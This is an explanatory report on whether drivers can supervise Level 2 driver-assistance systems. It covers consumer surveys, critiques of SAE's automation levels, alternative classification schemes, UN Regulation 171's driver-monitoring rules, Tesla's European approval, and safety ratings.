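*Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) reports a survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research organisation. Of 10,000 car owners invited, 1,380 responded. According to *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* (Metz, Wörle and Neukum, 2024), only about half of the adaptive cruise control users correctly answered questions about the system's basic functions and purpose.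 Lake County News' *AAA study* reports that about 25% of people with forward collision or lane departure warnings felt comfortable doing other things while driving. These features only warn the driver, so they are SAE Level 0, "No Driving Automation".

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. With about 200 users of each system, the sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the much lower figure for ProPILOT users.

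All three groups said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, with the system on. Many had needed to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. The published version, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), adds that some drivers tried to get around the attention reminders, though most found them helpful.

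The most detailed recent survey comes from Britain, where the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 in March 2025 (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026, *What Does It Mean?*). Ipsos asked them how much attention a driver needs to pay when each of several features is on. The five features in the table are all Level 2, so the correct answer for each was full attention.

| Feature | Full attention | Some or none | Don't know |
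|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 27% | 26% | 47% |

People who had driven a car with some kind of driver assistance were wrong more often. For Autopilot, 50% of them gave a wrong answer, compared with 34% of people without that experience. Among those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 62% were wrong, compared with 20% of those who had never heard of them.

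Some of these gaps reflect confidence more than knowledge. Men were wrong about Autopilot more often than women (47% against 36%), but women more often said they didn't know (28% against 18%), so similar shares of men and women answered correctly (35% and 36%). The gap between experienced and inexperienced people may have a similar cause. Nor is that gap evidence that using Autopilot misleads people, because those counted as experienced could have used only something as simple as a parking aid.

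American surveys also find confusion. In a quiz of 4,000 owners by MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power, a majority thought driver assistance made a car fully self-driving, according to Streetsblog's *Study* (2021). In a later J.D. Power (2026) survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, 58% correctly identified full automation (Auto Dealer Today, *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic*, 2026), which should be one of the easier categories to recognise because the car does everything. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers' preferences had shifted towards Level 2, where they most need to understand their own role.

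### What human factors experts say

*A human factors perspective on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 12 researchers in the spring of 2015. One of them, Neville Stanton, shared Bainbridge's objection to designs that rely on constant human monitoring. He thought automated cars made sense only if the driver did not have to drive or supervise and was not liable.

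Until engineers could build such a car, Stanton preferred "background automation", in which a person drives and the system intervenes when something goes wrong. Automatic emergency braking, which SAE classes as Level 0, is an example.

Thierry Bellet described a conflict that American researchers found in a 1990s programme on automated highways. One reason for automating the roads was to let them carry more cars. But if drivers must be ready to take over in an emergency, cars have to travel more slowly and farther apart so that drivers have time to work out what is happening. The road then carries fewer cars than it would with manual driving.

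Nine of the 12 researchers belonged to the same European project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people working separately. Kyriakidis and colleagues used SAE's levels throughout the study, so the levels evidently didn't hide the difficulty of supervision from specialists who already knew about it.

### Whether the levels cause the confusion

Few drivers are likely to have read J3016. Their mistakes may come from advertising, a product's name or their own experience with the car. A driver who looked up the levels would find a fairly clear instruction in NHTSA's public chart, which describes the Level 2 driver as "fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

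The IIHS's 2022 results support this objection. All three systems were Level 2, so the label cannot explain why 53% of one group and 12% of another treated their cars as self-driving. The IIHS suggests that design and marketing contributed. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" suggests an aircraft system, while "ProPILOT Assist" sounds more like driver assistance. The owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

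Names can mislead people who have never used the product. An earlier IIHS survey gave participants the names of systems but not their makers. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*.

A system's design can also influence drivers who misunderstand it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering, but General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering. Owners of both kinds tended to think their system stayed on. They then watched a video of their own make of car approaching a pickup and trailer weaving in and out of their lane. Ford and Nissan owners were 48% less likely than the others to say they would carry on without touching the wheel.

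Each pair of carmakers included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the hands-on requirement is unlikely to explain the result. Other differences between the brands might explain it. People may also act differently in traffic than they say they would after watching a video. Still, if the steering design caused the result, it did so even though most owners did not understand the design, and a better label would not have had the same effect.

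The levels could still affect drivers indirectly, through the people who do use them, and most clearly through the law. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) calls J3016 a de facto standard that more and more legal frameworks apply. The Level 2 loophole in US state laws affects drivers whether or not they have heard of the levels.

The levels could also influence design. In a 2017 flow chart for "Automation Designers", SAE International asks whether a feature requires supervision by the driver during normal operation. The chart does not cover whether drivers can provide that supervision, and an engineer using it could easily fail to consider this. But Canellas and Haga, who blame the levels for unsafe cars, gave no example of a designer who had made this mistake.

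Regulators and carmakers use SAE's levels to explain automation to the public. This would still do some harm if simpler terms worked better, and researchers have directly tested whether they do.

### Tests of simpler terms

*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, the 2018 white paper from MIT's AgeLab, describes an experiment with 292 drivers, whose average age was a little over 60. Of these, 111 read SAE's names and definitions, and 181 read one of three alternative sets. For each type of automation, the drivers ticked the tasks they would perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They scored a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank.

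The best alternative terms scored significantly higher than SAE's for two of the six types, significantly lower for two and about the same for two. At Level 2, "Supervised Driving" averaged about 2.6 out of 5, where tossing a coin for each box would average 2.5. Its score was not significantly different from that of "Partial Driving Automation".

Two features of the test make the Level 2 result hard to interpret. First, an unsafe answer could score higher than a cautious one. The correct answer was to tick two of the four tasks, monitoring the environment and responding in an emergency. A driver who ticked all four scored 3, but one who ticked only the emergency response, and so would not have watched the road, scored 4. Second, the definition of "Supervised Driving" was confusing. It described technology that performs all the driving tasks, including "monitoring all road and vehicle conditions",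 but requires human supervision. Anyone who took this literally might have concluded that the car would do the monitoring.

Metz and colleagues compared SAE's chart with a description that BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, had written for ordinary users. In 2022, 107 people read a German translation of SAE's chart and 104 read BASt's version. Both groups then answered questions about Level 3, which BASt calls "automated mode", and understood it equally well. However, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because with groups of this size it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single question only if the gap was about 19 percentage points or more.

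Participants also read about four systems and judged whether each was Level 3. They judged the two Level 3 systems correctly about 75% of the time, but a Level 2 motorway system only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them therefore mistook a system that needs constant supervision for one that doesn't, and neither description prevented this. The system's name, "Motorway Pilot", may have contributed, since the two Level 3 systems had similar names, "Traffic Jam Pilot" and "City Pilot".

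Moss and colleagues' survey included a smaller change of wording. Respondents answered the same questions about "Full Self-Driving" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

| Answer | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | 12% | 4% |
| Some attention, ready to take over in some situations | 32% | 39% |
| Full attention needed | 33% | 36% |
| Driver can take hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
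| Driver can watch TV on a built-in screen | 18% | 13% |
| Driver can use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% |
| Driver can sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% |

The added word made the most dangerous answers less common, but the share of respondents who chose the correct answer, full attention, rose by only 3 points. Fewer people thought the car needed no attention, and more thought they only had to be ready to take over in some situations, which is close to the job of the fallback-ready user at Level 3. Respondents saw both names in the same survey, which may have drawn their attention to the extra word and exaggerated the changes. The answers about hands are harder to score than the others because some Level 2 systems allow hands-free driving.

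For Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 47% of respondents knew that the driver has full legal responsibility, but only 36% said that full attention was necessary. At least 11% therefore knew that the driver was fully responsible without recognising how much attention this requires. People may not understand what they have to do even when a system's name makes clear who is responsible.

### Replacements for the levels

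Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposed classifying cars by the driver's job when talking to consumers and legislators, while leaving SAE's levels to engineers. He originally had five modes. Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, describe a later version with four:

- driver assistance, in which a person drives and the car helps
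- supervised automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a licensed driver watches the road and intervenes
- autonomous operation, in which the car is responsible for driving and safety, with no human driver
- vehicle testing, in which a trained safety driver deals with dangerous behaviour by an unfinished system

For supervised automation, Koopman requires effective driver monitoring and a car that an ordinary driver can keep safe without special training. SAE requires neither for Level 2. He thinks these conditions limit supervised automation to keeping a lane and controlling speed on highways. He classifies a car that turns at intersections as vehicle testing. According to autoevolution, that category also includes any feature still in beta, and the company is then normally liable for crashes.

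In supervised automation, the driver is responsible for safety unless the car does something dangerous that a driver could not reasonably be expected to correct. This protects drivers from blame for what Koopman calls misbehaviours. It would also give manufacturers a reason to find out what drivers can correct, which the Level 2 label does not require them to know.

Koopman thus includes the difficulty of supervision in the classification itself. But his boundary at intersections is a judgement, and none of the experiments on missed failures has compared supervision on either side of it. Placing the boundary there would also classify owners of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as test drivers, who need special training under his scheme.

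The AgeLab researchers analyse the driver's job in more detail than SAE does. They add three tasks that automation creates: monitoring how the automation performs, responding to its messages and deciding when to use it. They argue that monitoring is closely tied to steering and speed control, so a driver who gives up control will watch the road less well. They therefore recommend that designers let the driver share the steering or give continuous feedback on what the car is doing.

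The researchers' proposed labels leave all of this out. They suggest just two terms, "driving" and "riding", because participants understood the two ends of the scale best. Any technology that needs a driver in the driver's seat counts as driving. This is easy to remember, and probably safer than a label that makes supervision sound restful. But a hands-free driver on a motorway may not feel that they are "driving".

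BASt uses three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. BASt researcher Elisabeth Shi explains in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety* that fatal crashes and earlier research had raised doubts about whether users and manufacturers understood driver assistance the same way. In *User communication*, BASt tells drivers in assisted mode to monitor the system and their surroundings constantly, "irrespective of the extent of support".

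Assisted mode covers both Level 1 and Level 2, so it is even broader than the category Koopman objects to. But BASt's wording has the advantage of warning drivers not to relax as the car does more. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* acknowledges that these terms give only general information about the user's role, and that drivers also need to know how to behave with a particular system.

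Some companies have their own schemes. According to Warg and colleagues, Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology, classifies systems by whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and whether they must keep their hands on the wheel. This divides Level 2 into hands-on and hands-off systems. Zenseact, a Swedish software company, distinguishes only between supervised and unsupervised functions.

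British law makes a similar distinction. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring for at least part of a journey. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat can be a "user-in-charge", who is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives but must take over when prompted. Someone supervising a Level 2 system remains the driver and never gains this status. Most of the Act was not yet in force in March 2026.

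The Act also lets the government reserve marketing terms for authorised self-driving vehicles. In its 2025 consultation, the Department for Transport says companies could not use these terms for driver assistance. Moss and colleagues suggest considering "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving" and several others for protection. Their list includes "Cruise Control", which seems a mistake, since protecting that term would stop carmakers from using it for ordinary cruise control. Restricting names would address a likely cause of confusion that changing SAE's levels would not.

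Toyota's lane centring and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are a useful test of these schemes, because they make very different demands on the supervisor.

| Scheme | Toyota, lane centring with cruise control | Tesla, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Koopman | Supervised automation | Vehicle testing |
| AgeLab | Driving | Driving |
| BASt | Assisted mode | Assisted mode |
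| Mobileye | Eyes on, hands on | Eyes on, hands off where the car allows it |
| Zenseact | Supervised | Supervised |
| British law | Driver | Driver |

Only Koopman's and Mobileye's schemes separate the two cars. Mobileye's does so by whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, which made no measurable difference to crashes on the Volvo test track. It would also put a hands-free motorway system in the same category as one that drives through cities. Koopman's distinction is closer to the difficulty of supervision, but it would still put two motorway systems with very different failure rates in the same mode. The other schemes state the driver's duty in plainer words but don't indicate how hard it is.

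### The case for keeping the levels

Fernández Llorca accepts that the levels have well-known problems, such as what should happen when a Level 3 user ignores a request to take over. He still considers them a "very solid basis" and thinks improving them makes more sense than starting over. Laws and technical documents already refer to them, and Warg and colleagues noted in 2023 that no alternative had been as widely accepted. The comprehension tests also give little reason to expect that new names alone would help.

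His own suggestion is to name the person's role at each level. The person would be an "assisted driver" at Levels 1 and 2, an "assistant driver" at Level 3, and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The names show that the machine helps the person at Levels 1 and 2, while the person helps the machine at Level 3. But "assisted" and "assistant" are easy to confuse, and they mark the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, which Metz's participants got wrong. "Assisted driver" also makes supervision sound like ordinary driving with some of the work removed.

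Another option is to keep the levels for assigning responsibility and describe the supervisor's job separately. SAE's usage specification, which adds the operating conditions to the level, already does part of this. A fuller description would cover which failures drivers should expect, how quickly they might have to respond and whether the car would detect that they had stopped watching. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) recommends that dealers give buyers, including buyers of used cars, information about the specific vehicle. It adds that researchers still need to determine what that information should contain, and how and when drivers should receive it.

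## Rules and ratings that set conditions on supervision

J3016 doesn't require a carmaker to check that anyone is watching the road. Barbara Wendling defended J3016 as a kind of constitution and said other documents would fill in the detail, so it matters what those documents require.

SAE's own documents add few conditions on supervision. In the interview SAE International published in 2021, Wendling also pointed to J3131, on the architecture of automated driving, and J3164, on manoeuvres and behaviours. Both mainly add definitions, as does J3114, on human factors. J3196 was to give non-binding guidance on driver monitoring.

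The US carmakers' voluntary principles, which PAVE publishes, are more practical. They call for driver monitoring as standard equipment on Level 2 cars, with systems that warn a disengaged driver and take corrective action if the warnings fail. But they set no time limits, so a company can follow them with a fairly weak system.

### UN Regulation 171

The most detailed binding rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply well beyond Europe. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", which UNECE equates with SAE Level 2. The EU added it to its vehicle safety law a year later, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025). Wendling described roughly this arrangement, in which SAE defines the category and someone else sets conditions on it.

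UNECE accepts a central part of the critics' argument in its introduction. It warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less over time, and may even mistake it for full automation.

The system may assist only while the driver is belted into the driver's seat and the car can monitor them. The drunk man in China who moved to the passenger seat would not have met this condition. The car must also have working automatic emergency braking, which J3016 doesn't require at Level 2.

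The car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It checks where the driver is looking mainly by tracking gaze, or head position if it can't determine gaze. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as looking at the road. If the driver looks away and ignores every warning, the car must respond by the times in the table. Manufacturers may design the car to respond sooner or skip stages.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
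|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin a safe stop | 650 m |

The sequence for hands off the wheel is slower. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin to stop within ten seconds after that.

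If a driver's inattention triggers more than one such stop, the system must stay off until the car is next started. A driver can therefore ignore a full set of warnings once and still use the system again on the same trip. Tesla's rule is stricter because its system switches off for the rest of the trip after several ignored warnings.

These limits would allow much of what went wrong in San Antonio. Like Ford's software, the UNECE rules allow a driver to look away for five continuous seconds and can count the driver as attentive again after a glance back of as little as 0.2 seconds. The rules also require that the glance be long enough for the situation and that manufacturers have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. An approval authority could reject Ford's design on those grounds, but the rules give no figure that would oblige it to.

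UNECE also requires the car to do some of the supervisor's work. The system must aim to detect the limits of its operating conditions and warn the driver when it approaches one. If it can't detect a limit, the manufacturer must show the authority why this is safe. J3016 leaves the detection of all these limits to the Level 2 driver.

Another clause addresses what Koopman calls misbehaviours. Whatever the system does, including when it fails, the driver must be able to correct it, allowing for their reaction time. The numerical limits don't guarantee this. During lane keeping, the system's sideways acceleration may build up by about 5 metres per second squared every second, and normally reach no more than 3 metres per second squared. Suppose a car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane and the system wrongly steers at both limits:

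- After 0.6 seconds, the acceleration reaches its maximum. The car has moved 0.18 metres and is drifting at 0.9 metres per second.
- It covers the other 0.62 metres in about 0.4 seconds.

The car reaches the line after one second, before a driver who needs 1.5 seconds can respond. Protection against a sudden swerve therefore depends on how strictly the authority applies the general clause.

### Hands-free driving

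UNECE left the provisions for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the car begins by itself blank in the original regulation. The first set of amendments allowed systems to skip hands-on requests and to begin manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules. A notice from the United Nations (2025) made the amendments binding from 26 September 2025.

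BMW needed a German exemption for its earlier Motorway Assistant. BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* explains that approval under the UN regulation removes that need, so the company can offer the iX3's system throughout Europe.

In May 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a further change and sent it for a vote in November. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the change would let cars drive hands-free at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between directions and no junctions or crossings at road level. The car would have to verify the road's characteristics over at least 500 metres or 30 seconds, and ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ends. The seven-second warning would improve on J3016, but only for limits the car can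 foresee.

A larger set of amendments would let cars start manoeuvres away from highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It would also strengthen the monitoring and warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party approved this draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June.

Some governments asked what evidence supported these extensions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China's representative asked whether anyone had shown the earlier version to be safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round added new uses and wasn't meant to fix safety deficiencies. This explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it doesn't answer the question about evidence. Norway also objected that hands-free driving and car-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance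 too close to automated driving.

### Tesla's European approval

European regulators are now applying these ideas to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. According to the Finnish transport regulator, Traficom (2026), RDW used a procedure for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

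RDW argued that "continuous strict monitoring of the driver" makes Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance. The later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* made the weaker claim that the system is "at least as safe". RDW also announced that it had approved a new name for the system, Tesla Assisted Driving, which is now in use.

Traficom views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But it says the driver's monitoring and intervention are the main way of managing risk, and questions how easily a driver can intervene. A hands-free driver must first take hold of a steering wheel that may be turning, while watching the traffic. Drivers can also let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, although the UN regulation forbids a default setting above the limit. Traficom notes that this flexibility helps when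 the car misreads a limit but also allows deliberate speeding.

In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, asked for the evidence behind RDW's decision. It asked how much hands-free driving slows reactions, whether the system detects a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. Experiments and road studies give good reasons to ask all three questions.

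EU governments postponed their discussion of wider approval until 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says they may vote then.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos are a reason to test whether the European version, which RDW approved, detects sleeping drivers. They are not direct evidence about that version, because RDW says it is not comparable to the American one.

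### China and the United States

China has also written a mandatory standard for Level 2. Its industry ministry announced the final version in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026). The standard covers system functions, data recording, manufacturers' safety guarantees, the driver interface, instructions and user training (Caixin, *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving*, 2026). The April draft required drivers to stay engaged and included measures against misuse (Xinhua, *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems*, 2026).

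China's standard divides Level 2 into systems that stay in one lane, systems that work across several lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. SAE rejects subdivisions because they might blur who is responsible for driving. China keeps the driver responsible in all three types, so a regulator can subdivide Level 2 without weakening the driver's duty.

The United States has no comparable rule. RDW describes the American system as self-certification, in which manufacturers put cars on sale and the authority checks them afterwards. Federal safety standards don't require driver monitoring at Level 2, so the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2026 to mandate it. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress ordered research on driver monitoring and named automation complacency as one of the problems to study. It let the Department of Transportation decide whether to issue a rule afterwards.

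NHTSA can order a recall when it finds a defect, as it sought to do with Autopilot, but this usually happens after crashes. Most state laws on autonomous vehicles cover only Level 3 and above. California restricts misleading names and marketing for Level 2 systems. These restrictions may give drivers a more accurate idea of what the systems can do, but they don't require any check that drivers are watching the road.

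### What the ratings found

Ratings fill part of this gap by giving carmakers a commercial reason to do more. In March 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It rated eleven poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, and General Motors' Super Cruise was one of the two rated marginal. Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise were all rated poor, BlueCruise within weeks of its two fatal crashes.

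For a good rating from the IIHS, a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, and escalate its warnings quickly. If the driver doesn't respond, it has to slow the car and keep the driver from turning it back on for the rest of the trip. It also has to stay off when the seat belt is unfastened or emergency braking is disabled, and work with a driver who adjusts the steering. The rating doesn't cover how well the car drives itself.

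Most systems on the list monitored the driver somehow and still rated poor, so Wendling's point that every Level 2 system had some form of monitoring is less reassuring. The ratings measure equipment and design, though, and don't show that drivers of higher-rated cars miss fewer failures.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, compares how much a car helps with driving with how well it keeps the driver engaged. If the help outstrips the engagement, the car gets little credit for the difference. In the first round of highway grades, in 2020, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for vehicle assistance but 36 for driver engagement. It was graded "Moderate", the second lowest of four grades, and ranked below less capable cars with better engagement.

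### Whether better automation requires better monitoring

If drivers supervise worse as automation improves, rules should require better systems to monitor the driver more closely. Euro NCAP's method comes closest to this, because a carmaker that improves only the automation gains little in the rating. But it is a consumer rating, and a carmaker can still sell a car with a low grade.

The UN regulation tightens its conditions as a system does more. If a car temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking, it isn't allowed to leave its lane. Under the change approved in May 2026, it also wouldn't be allowed to start a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds, compared with the five seconds allowed before a warning.

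These conditions depend on which tasks the system performs and where, not on how often it fails. Two motorway systems with very different failure rates can have the same five-second limit. A limit based on failure rates would be hard for a regulator to apply, because someone would first have to measure the rate, and it changes with each software update.

The IIHS wants the driver to start or confirm every lane change, which keeps the driver involved by restricting what the car can do. The UN amendments instead allow the car to start manoeuvres if it monitors the driver well enough. A carmaker could therefore satisfy the UN rules but lose marks with the IIHS for the same feature.

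### Objections to monitoring

False alarms are hard to avoid because a good supervisor is attentive most of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera checks a driver 10,000 times and the driver is inattentive in 1% of the checks. If the camera catches 95% of the inattentive moments and wrongly flags 2% of the attentive ones, the driver gets 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the warnings are false. With the same camera, a more attentive driver would get an even higher share of false warnings. A shorter time limit on glances could raise that share further by flagging more of the glances that driving requires.

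Drivers annoyed by the monitoring may switch the system off. The UN regulation doesn't let them disable the monitoring and keep the assistance, so the legitimate alternative is to drive by hand. That may not reduce safety much, since the IIHS's research hasn't clearly shown that the assistance prevents crashes. Drivers who buy devices to defeat the monitoring are a more serious problem. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, but no design is likely to stop every such device.

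A camera that watches a driver's face also raises privacy concerns. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to explain how they manage privacy. EU law requires distraction-warning systems to process data inside the car and keep no more than they need. But investigators want more data. The NTSB could describe the San Antonio driver's last glances only because the car had recorded them. A car could hold the last few seconds of gaze data and save them only after a crash, which would help investigators without creating a permanent record of every trip.

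The hardest objection to answer is that gaze doesn't fully show whether a driver is ready. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly detect "cognitive disengagement". Its working party has proposed that cars also assess changes in gaze direction, which could help identify a driver who is staring ahead without taking much in. This check would not identify the drivers on the Volvo test track who looked at the obstacle and expected the car to brake.
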